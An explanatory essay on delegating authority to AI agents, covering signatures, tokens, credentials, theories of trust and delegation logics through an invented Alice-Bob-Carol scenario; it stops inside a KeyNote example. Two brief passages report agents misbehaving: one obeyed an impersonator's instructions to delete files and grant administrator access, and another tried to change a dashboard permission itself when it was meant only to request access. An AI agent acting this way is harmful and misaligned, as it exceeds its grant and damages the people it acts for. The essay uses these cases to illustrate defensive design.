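# Delegating human authority to AI agents and putting human trust into machine-readable form

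## Two people, two agents and what the agents cannot check

Delegating to an AI agent means giving an AI system part of a person's or organisation's authority, so that it can book, buy or share things on their behalf. An agent chooses and takes actions with little supervision of each step. Engineers call the party whose authority it uses the principal, and a single act of delegation with its terms (who may do what, up to how much, until when) a grant. If every agent in a task belongs to one principal, someone can easily settle a doubt about a grant by asking that principal. This is harder when two people who trust each other each send an agent and the agents have to deal with each other directly, because neither agent has a standard way to check whether its own principal trusts the other agent's principal, or for what. Putting trust into machine-readable form means recording as much as possible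 about who trusts whom, and for what, as data that a program can test.

In an invented example, Alice and Bob work at different universities and trust each other as collaborators. For their current study, they have agreed that their agents may share the study's calendar and one dataset, and that Bob's agent may spend up to 2,000 euros of Alice's budget on instrument time until 31 March. Bob also trusts a colleague, Carol, whom Alice has never met. Alice and Bob agreed on the sharing in a video call. Alice approved the spending later in an email, writing that two thousand was fine until the end of March. Bob then told his agent in a chat window to go ahead.

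One morning in February, Alice's agent receives a message. The sender says it is Bob's agent, requests the dataset, and asks to charge 600 euros of microscope time to Alice's budget. It also says that Carol's agent will do part of the analysis and needs the dataset too, and all of these claims may be true.

### What Alice's agent has to establish

In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) name three things an outside party should be able to verify about an agent: that it is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that it has the permissions its actions require. Alice's agent needs to verify slightly more, because the agent it is checking is Bob's but the permission has to come from Alice.

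| What Alice's agent must establish | Where the answer is in February | Why that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Who is behind the other agent | In the message, which names Bob | Anyone can type Bob's name |
| Whether that agent really acts for Bob | In Bob's chat with his own agent | Alice's agent cannot see the chat, and anyone could write a fake transcript |
| What Alice has permitted | Partly in her email, partly in two people's memory of a call | The email covers the money and leaves out the calendar and the dataset |
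| Whether the permission still stands | In Alice's head, and in the receipts for anything Bob's agent has already spent | The email looks the same after she changes her mind or the money runs out |
| Whether Carol has any part in it | In Bob's head | Alice has made no decision about Carol |

Present agents can mistakenly take a name at face value. In one test in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an outsider adopted the display name of an agent's owner. In the original chat channel, the agent checked the account number behind the name and detected the impersonation, but in a new channel it accepted the outsider as its owner and obeyed instructions to delete files and hand over administrator access.

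Even a message that does come from Bob's agent carries no authority just because it arrived. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) formally separates delivering a message from authorising an action. It uses one map to record which agents can deliver messages to which others, and another to record whose joint endorsement each protected action, such as a payment, requires. A payment from Alice's budget needs Alice's endorsement, and no number of messages from Bob's or Carol's agent can replace it. The framework also assumes that the program that carries out an action cannot observe the true state of affairs directly. It has only a claim about that state, which may be wrong or out of date, and this is the problem in the fourth row of the table.

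Some of the difficulty goes away if Alice tells her agent what she has agreed to. Bob can also ring her and read out the address his agent writes from. For two people and one study this is a decent solution, and anything more elaborate should have to work better. It works less well when someone else has to decide. The facility that runs the microscope was not on the video call and cannot read Alice's mail, yet it must judge whether to charge her budget. Phone calls also don't scale to forty collaborators whose agents change every few months.

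Protocols for getting agents to work together do not necessarily fill this gap. In *MPAC*, Qian, Fang and Li (2026) propose one for agents of independent principals, where no one has authority over all the agents. They argue that two widely used protocols, the Model Context Protocol for connecting agents to tools and Agent-to-Agent for handing tasks between agents, assume that a single principal owns and trusts every agent involved. In their design, agents identify themselves and exchange credentials when they join a session, but Qian and colleagues leave out of scope how the parties issue identities, manage keys and tie trust to them.

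### Signatures, and whose key it is

Digital signatures are the usual tool for the first two rows of the table. Bob's software generates a pair of related keys, which are very large numbers. He keeps the private key secret and can give the public key to anyone. To sign a statement, the software usually condenses the text into a short string and computes a signature from that string and the private key. Alice's agent receives the text and the signature, condenses the text in the same way, and uses Bob's public key to check the signature against the result. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) specifies the procedure for federal agencies in its *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023).

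Suppose Bob signs a statement that the agent holding a certain key acts for him in the joint study until 31 March. If somebody changes March to May, the signature check fails. Alice's agent can then conclude only that the signature does not match this text and this key. It cannot tell which date is right.

A successful signature check also does not prove who signed the message. NIST points out that anyone can generate a pair of keys, sign a message and claim that the signatory was the President of the United States. The signature will still pass the check. Alice's agent therefore needs a source other than the message to confirm that the public key is Bob's. Bob can give Alice the key in person, or an organisation that both of them accept can sign a certificate linking his name to the key.

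The other weakness is copying. According to NIST's *Glossary* of digital identity terms, a signature does not protect against replay, in which an attacker captures a genuine message and sends it again. An impostor could copy Bob's signed sentence and present it. To prevent this, Alice's agent sends a fresh random value as a challenge, the other agent signs it with its own private key, and Alice's agent checks the result against the key named in Bob's sentence. An impostor without the private key cannot produce a valid signature.

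### Knowing who is asking, and knowing what they may do

The challenge is an example of authentication, which establishes who or what is at the other end. Authorisation is when a principal permits a specified action. Bob's agent could pass every authentication test and then request a second dataset that Alice never mentioned.

Vivek Vuppala, who builds AI products for companies, describes a small accident of this sort in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*. Vuppala's team was testing an assistant that could file requests for access to company dashboards. A tester told it that the owner of one dashboard was away and that the work was due the next day. Almost immediately, the agent tried to change the permission itself instead of filing a request. Vuppala argues that a sign-in identifies who is asking and the request states what they want, but neither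 determines what the agent is allowed to do about it.

Software commonly carries authorisation in a token, a string of characters that a program presents to a service in place of a password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) gives the example of a woman who wants a printing company to print photos she keeps on a photo-sharing site. She approves the request after signing in to a server that the site trusts, and the server issues the company a token, so the company never sees her password. The token has a specific scope and lifetime. Scope, taken broadly, is all the actions, resources, amounts and times that a grant covers. The scope for Bob's agent would be the study's calendar, the one dataset, and instrument time up to 2,000 euros until 31 March.

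In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) observe that an agent may present a valid token yet lack the delegated authority for the specific action it is attempting. They would have the system check "whose authority is exercised, for what task" at each action. For example, Bob's agent might use a valid general purchasing token to buy a laptop, even though nothing Alice agreed to covers that purchase.

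A token also depends on an arrangement between the server that issues it and the services that accept it. Alice's university can issue one for its own data store. The microscope facility may have no such arrangement with Alice's university, and what it could use is a statement from Alice that it can check for itself. A signed digital statement that a third party can check for origin and alteration is a credential. (NIST uses the same word for a record that ties a person's identity to their means of signing in, and everyday speech uses it for passwords, so writing about agents can be confusing on this point.)

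Sporny, Longley and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0*, describe three roles for such a statement. The issuer makes it, the holder keeps and presents it, and the verifier checks it. If Alice signs the terms of her agreement with Bob, she is the issuer, Bob's agent is the holder and the microscope facility is the verifier. Sporny and colleagues list individuals among the possible issuers, so Alice can issue a credential without being an institution. They also say that verifying a credential does not show that its contents are true. Alice could sign a statement that her budget has 2,000 euros left when it has 300. The facility would find the signature valid but would still have to decide by its own rules whether to rely on her word.

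### Why a borrowed password is something else

Alice could save time by sending Bob's agent her password for the university's purchasing system. The microscope booking would then go through that afternoon.

In *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci, Caballero and colleagues compare this to a nightclub that admits each member by a secret code. If a member tells a friend the code, the friend can get in too. The member can then shut the friend out only by changing the code for both of them, and the club cannot tell which of the two came on a given night. Bucci and colleagues call this impersonation, though the word does not imply deceit here, since Alice would have handed over the password willingly. For delegation, they require that the giver can withdraw the permission separately and that each use can be attributed to the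 party that received it.

With Alice's password, Bob's agent can reach everything in the system that she can. The 2,000-euro ceiling and the March date are only instructions that the agent may or may not follow. Alice has to change the password to end the arrangement, which also cuts off any other program she gave it to. Anyone who breaks into the machine where Bob's agent stores the password gets access to her whole account. Hardt lists all of these problems among the reasons for inventing tokens. The purchasing log also shows Alice, rather than Bob's agent, booking the microscope.

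If Alice lends Bob's agent her own API key, the string that a service gives an account holder so that programs can use the account, the service still treats the agent as Alice. If the service lets her create a separate key for the agent, one that she can cancel on its own and that has its own log entries, she is delegating, even though the key is still a string of characters. Spending limits on that key would be useful, but they don't determine whether she is delegating. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, uses "impersonation" broadly enough to include tokens restricted in scope or time, or to a single use. Such a token might limit Bob's agent to 2,000 euros, but the service would still treat the agent as Alice. Under delegation, as the document defines it, the agent keeps its own identity and the service can identify it as representing somebody else.

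Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that NIST has seen people "oversharing" by lending their logins to agents. The Japanese technology site @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* reports that a NIST blog post of 27 August 2026 warned that sharing a login makes it hard to establish who performed an action, and that long-lived API keys can be poor evidence of who is using them.

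Password managers offer a partial remedy. Biometric Update's *Delegated identity stack emerges for AI agents to authenticate, act and pay* describes a 1Password product for Anthropic's model Claude that asks the user for biometric approval and then fills the login into the web page, so the model never sees the password. This prevents the leak, but the website still receives the user's own login and cannot tell from the login alone that an agent is using it.

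### Carol, and what is left to write down

Carol's case shows a problem that better passwords would not solve. Bucci and colleagues describe a shared computer on which the owner of a file adds a stranger to the file's access list because a friend asked. The log records that the owner made the change, but not that the friend requested it. If the stranger misuses the file, the owner has nobody to hold responsible. If the friend later asks the owner to remove the stranger, the owner has to rely on memory to decide whether the friend has any say in it. Alice would be in the same position if her agent let Carol's agent in because of February's message.

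Bucci and colleagues think bans on delegating access tend to backfire, because a party under such a ban can still share its own secret or relay requests. If Bob's agent were forbidden to delegate its access, it could still fetch the dataset and forward it to Carol's agent, and Alice's records would show only Bob's agent as a reader. Alice would probably prefer a record showing that Bob let Carol in and is responsible for her.

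Biometric Update reports that NIST is still looking for baseline requirements, including how to identify agents, tell them from people and establish that a delegation exists. Alice and Bob need to work out which parts of their understanding they can make checkable, and how. Identifiable parties could sign or confirm that a key is Bob's, that an agent acts for him, and that Alice allows 2,000 euros until 31 March and has not withdrawn that permission. Alice's confidence in Bob as a collaborator, which is why she agreed to any of this, is harder to put in that form. So is her likely answer about Carol, since nobody has asked her yet.

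## Trust, reliance and authorisation

Alice can trust Bob with a dataset without trusting him to chair a meeting. Trust is a willingness to rely on someone for a particular matter, with something at stake, so a statement of trust must specify at least who trusts, whom they trust, and for what. Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), writes this as "A trusts B with valued thing C". Marsh, in *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept* (1994), says he might trust his brother to drive him to the airport, but certainly not to fly the plane. Marsh also allows the statement to include a time, since Alice may trust Bob less this week than last.

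A record that reads "Alice trusts Bob" is therefore no use to the microscope facility. Adding "for instrument time up to 2,000 euros" helps, but leaves "trusts" undefined. Philosophers and social scientists disagree about what it means, and each account would require different data in the record.

### What each account would put in a record

The sociologist Diego Gambetta defines trust as the probability Alice assigns to Bob doing a certain thing, before she can check whether he has, when it affects what she does. Chandrasekharan (2002) calls this the commonly accepted definition, judging by how often it appears. Gambetta adds that calling someone trustworthy means the probability is high enough to consider cooperating with them, in a passage quoted in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2000). A record based on this definition would be short, naming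 Alice, Bob and the action and giving the probability and a date. It would also need Alice's threshold for cooperating, because 0.8 may be high enough for sharing a calendar but too low for sharing the dataset.

The political scientist Russell Hardin looks at Bob's reasons instead. In Hardin's account, which he calls encapsulated interest, Alice trusts Bob because she thinks he values their relationship and so has reasons of his own to take her interests seriously (*Trust and Trustworthiness*, 2002). The record would then list what Bob stands to lose, perhaps a joint grant application and two unfinished papers, and it should lapse when those stakes do. A third party could check some of this but might still reach a different conclusion from Alice's, since Hardin's *The Street-Level Epistemology of Trust* ties a person's capacity to trust to what that person happens to know. It is also disputed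 whether this is trust at all. *Trust, Distrust, and Power* reports the philosopher Lawrence Becker's objection that trust of this kind is in the end indistinguishable from knowledge and power, but calls the objection considerably over-simplified.

Baier would call much of what Hardin describes reliance rather than trust. Shoppers can rely on a shopkeeper's concern for profit to keep poisoned food off the shelves. They trust the shopkeeper if they also count on some good will towards them. Kant's neighbours, who told the time by his regular habits, might have been disappointed if he slept in one day, but he would not have let them down. Baier first defines trust as accepted vulnerability to another person's possible but unexpected ill will.

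Baier also thinks that trusting someone with a thing usually means leaving them some discretion over how to look after it. In one of her examples, a parent sends a child to post a letter and the child finds the mailbox sealed. The parent trusts the child to bring the letter home instead of leaving it on the ledge, although nobody gave an instruction for that. Discretion has limits, and a babysitter who paints the nursery purple has overstepped them, however kind the motive. Both the discretion and its limits are hard to put into a record. Alice trusts Bob to deal sensibly with unexpected problems in their study, but she can't list them in advance. She could write "use your judgement", but no program could test an action against that.

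Castelfranchi and Falcone think a bare probability leaves out most of what people want to know. They imagine an anxious father whose daughter is being walked home by a boy from her brother's school. The father asks his son about the boy's character and upbringing, not the probability of an assault. On their account, trust is a structure of beliefs and goals, including beliefs about whether the other person is able and willing to do the task. These beliefs produce a continuous degree of trust. The truster then makes an all-or-nothing decision about whether to rely on the person, which depends partly on how much risk the truster will accept.

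The separate beliefs matter because the same degree of trust can call for different precautions. Alice's trust in Bob might be 0.7 because she doubts that he understands the file format, or because she doubts that he will keep the data confidential. Sending him a guide to the format would help only with the first doubt. A record based on this account would need separate entries for Bob's competence and willingness, the sources of each belief, and Alice's tolerance for risk. It would be the longest of the four records, and also the most useful for deciding what safeguards to add.

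### Evidence, attitude, decision and permission

A record of trust might hold four different things, and people often run them together.

| What the record holds | Example from the joint study | Who could vouch for it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about Bob | He returned the last two datasets on time | Anyone who saw it, such as the manager of the data store |
| Alice's attitude to Bob | She is confident that he won't pass the data on | Alice |
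| Alice's decision to rely on him | She has cancelled her own microscope booking and is counting on his | Alice, and anyone who can see the cancellation |
| Alice's permission | Bob's agent may spend up to 2,000 euros until 31 March | Alice, provided the budget is hers to commit |

Suppose Alice and Bob fall out, but the funder's rules oblige her to give the dataset to every named investigator. She signs the permission and Bob's agent gets the file, although she no longer trusts him with it. Christianson (2013), in *Living in an Impossible World*, mentions other reasons for going ahead without thinking someone trustworthy: there may be no alternative, or an insurer may have agreed to cover the loss. (He uses "trust" for going ahead in this way, which is closer to the third row of the table than the second.)

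A person can also trust someone without having the authority to give them permission. Alice might be happy to let Bob run the microscope unsupervised at night, but it belongs to the facility, so a signed statement from her would be sincere but would not authorise him to use it. Someone can also permit an action without relying on it. For example, Alice could authorise the spending when Bob's agent books instrument time as a fallback, but keep her own booking so that she doesn't depend on the agent's.

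Alice's attitude is harder to separate from her decision. In the trust circle, a drama exercise, someone closes their eyes and falls backwards for the others to catch. In *The Reasons of Trust*, Hieronymi (2008) reports the philosopher Richard Holton's view that the faller can decide to trust the others while being quite uncertain that they will catch her. Hieronymi disagrees, and describes two people who have agreed to meet for dinner. One learns that the other's friends are celebrating elsewhere that evening and doubts that the other will come, but goes to the restaurant anyway. The doubter entrusts the evening to the other person without fully trusting them. If the other person turns up and hears about the doubt, Hieronymi thinks they could rightly complain of a lack of trust.

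Hieronymi's argument rests on the reasons people have for trusting. It would be good for the study if Alice trusted Bob. This can support a decision to send him the data, but not a belief that he will keep it confidential, because it has no bearing on whether he will. Baier similarly thinks that most adults cannot accept the invitation "Trust me!" at will. If Holton is right, Alice can sometimes decide to trust, and the second and third rows of the table are more alike than Hieronymi allows. Permission is still different on either view, because Alice can grant it at will for any reason, good or bad.

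For a 600-euro booking, the facility needs Alice's permission and perhaps evidence that her budget has enough money. It does not need to know how far she trusts Bob. That information could help Alice's own agent decide whether to refuse, ask her or go ahead if it receives a request that her permission does not cover.

### Putting numbers on trust

Marsh's thesis is an early attempt to give software agents this kind of knowledge. He distinguishes three kinds of trust: basic trust, which is an agent's general disposition to trust, general trust in a particular party, and situational trust in that party for a particular matter. Each has a value of at least −1 and less than +1. Zero means no trust, as with a stranger, and negative values mean distrust. Marsh excludes +1 because it would be blind trust, and he thinks an agent that trusts blindly has stopped considering the other party at all.

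As Chandrasekharan sets it out, the basic model has two formulas:

situational trust = utility × importance × general trust

cooperation threshold = perceived risk ÷ (perceived competence + general trust) × importance

The agent cooperates if situational trust exceeds the threshold. Suppose Alice's general trust in Bob is 0.75, and having him book the microscope has a utility to her of 0.8 and an importance of 0.5. Her situational trust is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 0.3. If she puts the risk at 0.6 and Bob's competence at 0.75, the threshold is 0.6 ÷ (0.75 + 0.75) × 0.5, or 0.2, so her agent should cooperate.

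Importance multiplies both sides of the comparison, so changing it alone doesn't affect the decision. If it falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the two figures become 0.06 and 0.04, and Alice decides the same way unless she also changes her estimate of the risk. The first formula can also turn distrust into trust, because multiplying two negatives gives a positive. If Alice distrusts someone at −0.5 and the situation would harm her at −0.5, then with an importance of 1 her situational trust is +0.25. Marsh offered the formalism for others to correct, and its precision makes faults like these easy to find.

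Chandrasekharan has a deeper complaint, which is that the model treats a situation as a sort of box with a label on it. He imagines a passenger whose regular taxi driver has always driven safely. Today the driver walks out of a bar, showing no sign of drink. The passenger would probably not get in, although the driver still meets all the criteria in the model. (The driver may only have gone in to look for a friend.)

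A single number also doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. Marsh would give zero to a stranger, but a long and mixed history can lead to zero too. Jøsang's *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities* separates the two cases. His subjective logic represents a person's view of a statement, such as "Carol will keep the dataset confidential", as an opinion with three main parts that add up to 1: belief that the statement is true, disbelief, and uncertainty. A fourth figure, the base rate, is the probability to assume when there is no evidence. The opinion converts to an ordinary probability equal to the belief plus the uncertainty multiplied by the base rate.

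With a base rate of 0.5, a stranger at (0, 0, 1) and someone with an evenly mixed record at (0.45, 0.45, 0.1) both have a probability of 0.5. An agent that saw only the probability could not tell them apart, though it would make sense to find out more about the stranger first.

Subjective logic can also combine opinions that belong to different people. Say that Bob's opinion that Carol will keep the data confidential is (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), and that Alice's opinion of Bob as a judge of such things is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). To discount Bob's opinion, Alice's agent multiplies his belief and his disbelief by her belief in him. Everything else becomes uncertainty:

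- belief: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56
- disbelief: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08
- uncertainty: 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36

Alice's derived opinion of Carol is (0.56, 0.08, 0.36). If Alice considered Bob entirely unreliable, the result would be (0, 0, 1). This seems right, because praise from an unreliable judge is not evidence against Carol.

The base rate now matters a good deal. At a base rate of 0.5, the derived opinion amounts to a probability of 0.74. If Alice thinks that only one unknown analyst in ten can be relied on to keep data confidential, the base rate is 0.1 and the probability falls to about 0.6. A cut-off of 0.7 would admit Carol in the first case and exclude her in the second, even though the evidence about her is the same.

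### Where the numbers would come from

One answer is to count past dealings. Some of the models surveyed in *A Review of Theoretical and Practical Challenges of Trusted Autonomy* (Abbass, Leu and Merrick, 2016) start by scoring each dealing 1 if the other party kept the agreement and 0 if not. A common rule for turning such counts into an opinion divides the number of good outcomes and the number of bad outcomes each by the total number of dealings plus 2, then treats what is left of 1 as uncertainty. Seven good dealings and one bad one give Bob's (0.7, 0.1, 0.2).

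By the same rule, Alice's opinion of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) would require sixteen good outcomes and two bad ones from following Bob's recommendations, since the opinion is about Bob as a judge of other people. Few colleagues have followed eighteen of each other's recommendations. If Alice has followed three and all went well, her opinion of Bob's judgement is (0.6, 0, 0.4), and her belief in Carol drops from 0.56 to 0.42. More probably, she would enter 0.8 because Bob has been good to work with, which is different from trusting his judgement of other people.

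It is also doubtful whether Alice's 0.8 and Bob's 0.7 are on the same scale. Abbass and colleagues describe a model by Griffiths and Luck in which trust values are meaningful only in comparison with one another. Alice could use such values to rank her own collaborators, but multiplying one of hers by one of Bob's would mean very little. Burgess (2026) argues more generally, in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, that each autonomous party, human or machine, has its own internal language, and that no authority can make these languages agree without the parties' consent. The same word, and presumably the same number, may therefore mean different things to different parties.

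Alice and Bob could agree on what counts as a good outcome, including whether a complete dataset delivered a week late qualifies. Their counts would then be comparable on that one matter. HandWiki's *Evidence-based Subjective Logic* (2022) describes a variant that discounts the evidence behind an opinion instead of the opinion itself. For this to work, Bob would presumably have to disclose something about his dealings with Carol, and he might reasonably refuse. Trust scores for agents raise the same questions on a larger scale, because the people who read them usually had no part in deciding what to count.

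### Whether Alice has to trust Carol

Discounting gives Alice's agent a trust score for Carol, but it does not determine whether Alice's trust in Bob should commit her to trusting Carol at all. Christianson and Harbison (1997) argue in *Why isn't trust transitive?* that it should not. They object to arrangements that let Bob add to the list of parties Alice trusts without her explicit consent, and sometimes without her knowledge, because she would then have no way to limit her risks.

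Christianson's later paper sets out an apparent proof that trust is transitive and shows where it fails. He treats "Alice trusts Bob about X" as a rule: if Alice believes that Bob says X, she believes X. He then splits this rule into two stronger assumptions. If Alice trusts Bob's competence, she believes X whenever she believes that Bob believes X. If she trusts his honesty, she believes that Bob believes X whenever she believes that he says X.

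1. Alice trusts Bob's competence and honesty about X.
2. Alice believes that Bob trusts Carol about X.
3. Alice believes that Carol says X.
4. If Bob knew what Alice knows, he would believe that Carol says X.
5. Since Bob trusts Carol about X, he would then believe X.
6. Since Alice trusts Bob's competence, she should believe X as well.

Christianson finds an error in the fourth step of the apparent proof that Alice must trust Carol. Alice knows what Carol said to her, but it does not follow that Carol would say the same thing to Bob, or that Bob would take it in the same way. The proof also never uses the assumption that Bob is honest, so it would work just as well if he were a liar.

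In his counterexample, Carol holds a back-up copy of Bob's key and is about to lose power while he is offline. She can broadcast the key, so that Bob is sure to have it, or destroy it, so that nobody else can get it. Bob has a policy on which matters more, but Alice does not know it. Carol asks Alice to tell Bob that his key is a certain string of characters. Bob knows this means Carol has destroyed the key. If Alice trusted Carol just because Bob does, she would believe the string was his key. Bob has not betrayed Alice, since he hasn't said anything to her.

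The proof and the counterexample are about believing what people say, but Alice's question is whether to let Carol handle data. Another of Christianson's examples is closer to her question. Bob recommends to Alice the garage where Carol services his car, because the work has always been excellent. Carol does excellent work for Bob because she fancies him, and Alice gets an inferior deal. Bob was honest and his own trust in Carol was justified, but his evidence didn't apply to Alice, whom Carol had no wish to impress.

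Some security engineers do treat trust as transitive. *Transitive Trust*, from Columbia University's computer science department, gives the rule that if A trusts B and B trusts C, then A trusts C, often without knowing it. Much of this disagreement is about vocabulary. In one engineering usage that Christianson mentions, Alice trusts anyone who has the power to violate her security policy, whether she likes it or not, and that exposure does pass along a chain. *Normative trust as an equivalence relation* calls it reliance. An airline passenger who relies on the pilot also relies on the ground crew who maintain the plane. But the paper acknowledges that one can trust someone who trusts a person one distrusts. If Bob's agent forwards the dataset to Carol's, Alice immediately depends on Carol, whether or not she is willing to.

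People regularly and sensibly act on recommendations, which is the best reply to Christianson and Harbison. Chandrasekharan calls trust weakly transitive, meaning that if Bob recommends Carol to Alice for some task, Alice might come to trust her for it. He adds that Bob may be passing on his experience of Carol, rather than his trust, for Alice to weigh herself. Josang and Pope (2005), in *Semantic Constraints for Trust Transitivity*, accept that trust can pass along a chain but set requirements for when a chain is valid. In Alice's case, she must at least trust Bob's recommendations of analysts, which is different from trusting his analysis, and he must recommend Carol for handling this kind of data. The garage example shows that even this may not be enough.

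All of this is consistent with Christianson, who objects to trust that spreads automatically. His repaired rule applies only to what Bob says to Alice, and she remains free to add further assumptions. The PGP web of trust, in which people sign each other's encryption keys, has the same problem when trust passes on too freely.

People also seem to discount trust more steeply than multiplication would suggest when it passes from one person to the next. Overcoming Bias' *The transitivity of trust* considers a secret told to a friend who wants to share it with another trusted friend. If each friend has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, the combined risk is about 2 per cent, but most people would probably feel much less secure than that. So even if Alice had reliable numbers, a formula might admit Carol when Alice would have refused.

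### What a signature can make true

A credential can record a statement of the attitude behind an authorisation as well as the authorisation itself. Alice can sign the sentence "I trust Bob with the dataset", just as people sign references for each other. But her signature has a different effect when she states that she trusts Bob than when she authorises him to use the dataset.

Christianson distinguishes between believing a statement because someone made it and believing that someone made it true by saying it. If Bob controls the allocation of keys and tells Alice that her key is K, then K is her key because he said so. Permission works the same way. If Alice has the authority to commit a budget, she gives permission by signing the terms, whatever her motive. But signing "I trust Bob" doesn't make it true that she trusts him. She might sign it out of politeness or because a form requires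 it. Her trust can also end without her doing anything, while the permission lasts until it expires or she withdraws it.

The best objection is that software doesn't need the missing part. Christianson himself says that Alice trusts Bob if she believes he will respect her interests, or at least commits to behaving as if he will. He suggests that readers uneasy about attributing beliefs to machines read "believes" as "is authorised to act as if". On this view, trust between agents is only a commitment to act, so a credential that committed Alice's agent to act on Bob's word about the study would record her trust completely.

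This works only for requests that Alice has foreseen. If Bob's agent asks for a second dataset, or says that Carol's agent will do part of the analysis, Alice has made no commitment about either. Her attitude to Bob would help determine her answer, much as the parent's trust covers the sealed mailbox. She could add a rule that Bob may admit any analyst he supervises, but that would only widen the permission, and the next unexpected request would fall outside it too.

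A signed statement of trust is still useful here as evidence. If Alice has signed that she trusts Bob's judgement of analysts, that gives her agent a reason to ask her about Carol instead of turning Carol's agent away, but not a reason to hand over the data.

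## Proving delegation from signed statements

When Bob's agent asks the microscope facility to charge 600 euros to Alice's budget, the facility's software has to combine three signed statements to decide whether the booking is justified. One ties a key to Bob, another ties the agent's key to Bob, and the third contains Alice's permission. Researchers at Digital Equipment Corporation developed rules for this kind of reasoning, which *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) presents as a small logic.

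### "Says" and "speaks for"

In this logic, a principal is anything that can be the source of a statement. This is broader than the meaning used so far, since it includes machines, groups and cryptographic keys as well as people. Keys count as principals because a person cannot tell a computer anything directly. The facility receives only a message whose signature matches a certain key, and has to infer who signed it.

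For a key, "K says s" means that statement s arrived with a signature that matches K. For a person, "Bob says s" means that others may proceed as though Bob had uttered s, even if he never uttered or saw it.

The main rule concerns a relation called "speaks for":

if A speaks for B, and A says s, then B says s

The handoff rule allows B to create this relation:

if B says that A speaks for B, then A speaks for B

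Lampson and colleagues justify the handoff rule by noting that B could have asked A to say s, with the same effect, if A is competent and available. That condition matters for agents. If Bob's agent had to ask him each time, Bob might sometimes refuse, and a handoff removes his chance to do so.

Suppose the facility already holds the public key of Bob's university and accepts it without further proof, which makes the key a trust anchor. The facility can then reason as follows.

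1. The university's key speaks for the university.
2. The university's key says that Bob's key speaks for Bob. (This is a signed certificate.)
3. So the university says that Bob's key speaks for Bob.
4. The facility trusts the university on this point, so Bob's key does speak for Bob.
5. Bob's key says that the agent's key speaks for Bob. (Bob signed this when he set up the agent.)
6. So Bob says that the agent's key speaks for Bob.
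7. By the handoff rule, the agent's key speaks for Bob.
8. The agent's key says "book the microscope for 600 euros". (This is the signed request.)
9. So Bob says "book the microscope for 600 euros".

Step 4 depends on a decision by the facility. In *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*, Abadi, Burrows and colleagues (1993) write such a decision as "A controls s", meaning that if A says s, then s holds. They describe this as trust in A on s. The facility might let the university control only statements about which keys belong to the university's staff.

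February's message was not supported by any step like step 5. The sender only reported that Bob wanted something. The logic treats this as quoting Bob, and someone who quotes Bob may be mistaken or lying. A service can accept quoted requests from particular senders, but Abadi and colleagues consider this hardly satisfactory in general and prefer a signed delegation. Once Bob has signed one, his agent can present it without contacting him again.

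*Authentication in the Taos Operating System* (Wobber, Abadi and colleagues, 1994) describes an operating system that used the logic's formal rules to check credentials, efficiently enough to support a substantial number of users.

### Why "speaks for" grants too much

The proof above works for any statement, not only for bookings. If the agent's key signs "I resign from the university", Bob counts as having resigned. The agent could also sign a statement that the key of Carol's agent speaks for Bob. Bob would then count as saying so, and the handoff rule would apply again, giving Carol's agent all of Bob's authority too. The facility also concludes "Bob says", which hides the agent's part in the request, much as a borrowed password would.

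The problem is worse for groups, because the handoff rule would let any member add new members. Abadi and colleagues decline to adopt the rule as a general axiom for this reason. If "the study team" were a principal and Alice and Bob each spoke for it, Bob could add Carol without asking Alice.

One remedy is to limit "speaks for" to certain statements. Lampson and colleagues mention a version that covers only, for example, requests to read a particular file. If the agent's key speaks for Bob only about microscope bookings, the resignation and the statement about Carol's agent have no effect, since neither is a booking. Bob can get a similar result by handing off the role "Bob as microscope user" instead of "Bob". The facility decides what someone in that role may do.

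Neither restriction necessarily shows that an agent made the request. To show this, Lampson and colleagues add a compound principal, "B for A", meaning B acting on behalf of A. Bob must sign the delegation and his agent must accept it, because both contribute to statements made by "Bob's agent for Bob". The facility can then give this compound principal different rights from Bob himself. In an example from Abadi and colleagues, a file server blocks a workstation known to be malicious from reading a user's files, even though the user has logged on to that workstation.

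All of this proves only that Bob, or Bob's agent acting for Bob, wants a booking. The booking would be paid for with Alice's money, so if the facility's policy is that Alice controls charges to her budget, the facility also needs a statement from her.

### What trust management asks

Systems traditionally handle a signed request by identifying who signed it and then looking up the name in a list of permissions. Blaze, Feigenbaum and Lacy (1996), in *Decentralized Trust Management*, consider this unnecessarily indirect. A certificate that ties a key to a name shows who holds the key, but the system has to determine whether the key can be trusted for the requested purpose. In a January 1996 mailing list message, *"trust management" vs. "certified identity"*, Blaze describes the plan as abandoning certified identity in favour of working out what a key is trusted to do.

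Blaze, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1999), in *The Role of Trust Management in Distributed Systems Security*, formalise the problem as deciding whether a set of credentials C proves that a request r complies with a local policy P. A separate program, the trust-management engine, computes the answer from all three. Here r is the 600-euro booking, signed with the agent's key, and C contains Alice's permission to Bob and Bob's permission to his agent. P needs no signature because the facility wrote it, and it might be the rule that the key on file for a budget can authorise charges to that budget.

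PolicyMaker, the first engine of this kind, allowed people to write credentials and policies as programs. This was very flexible, but in its most general form the question became undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can always answer it. PolicyMaker therefore handled a restricted class of programs for which an efficient method exists. Its successor, KeyNote, has a small fixed language without loops, so the resources needed to evaluate a credential grow only in proportion to its length. In simplified form, Alice's credential might read:

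```
Authorizer:  Alice's key
Licensees:   Bob's key
Conditions:  action is "book instrument time"
             and price <= 2000
             and date <= 31 March
Signature:   Alice's signature
```

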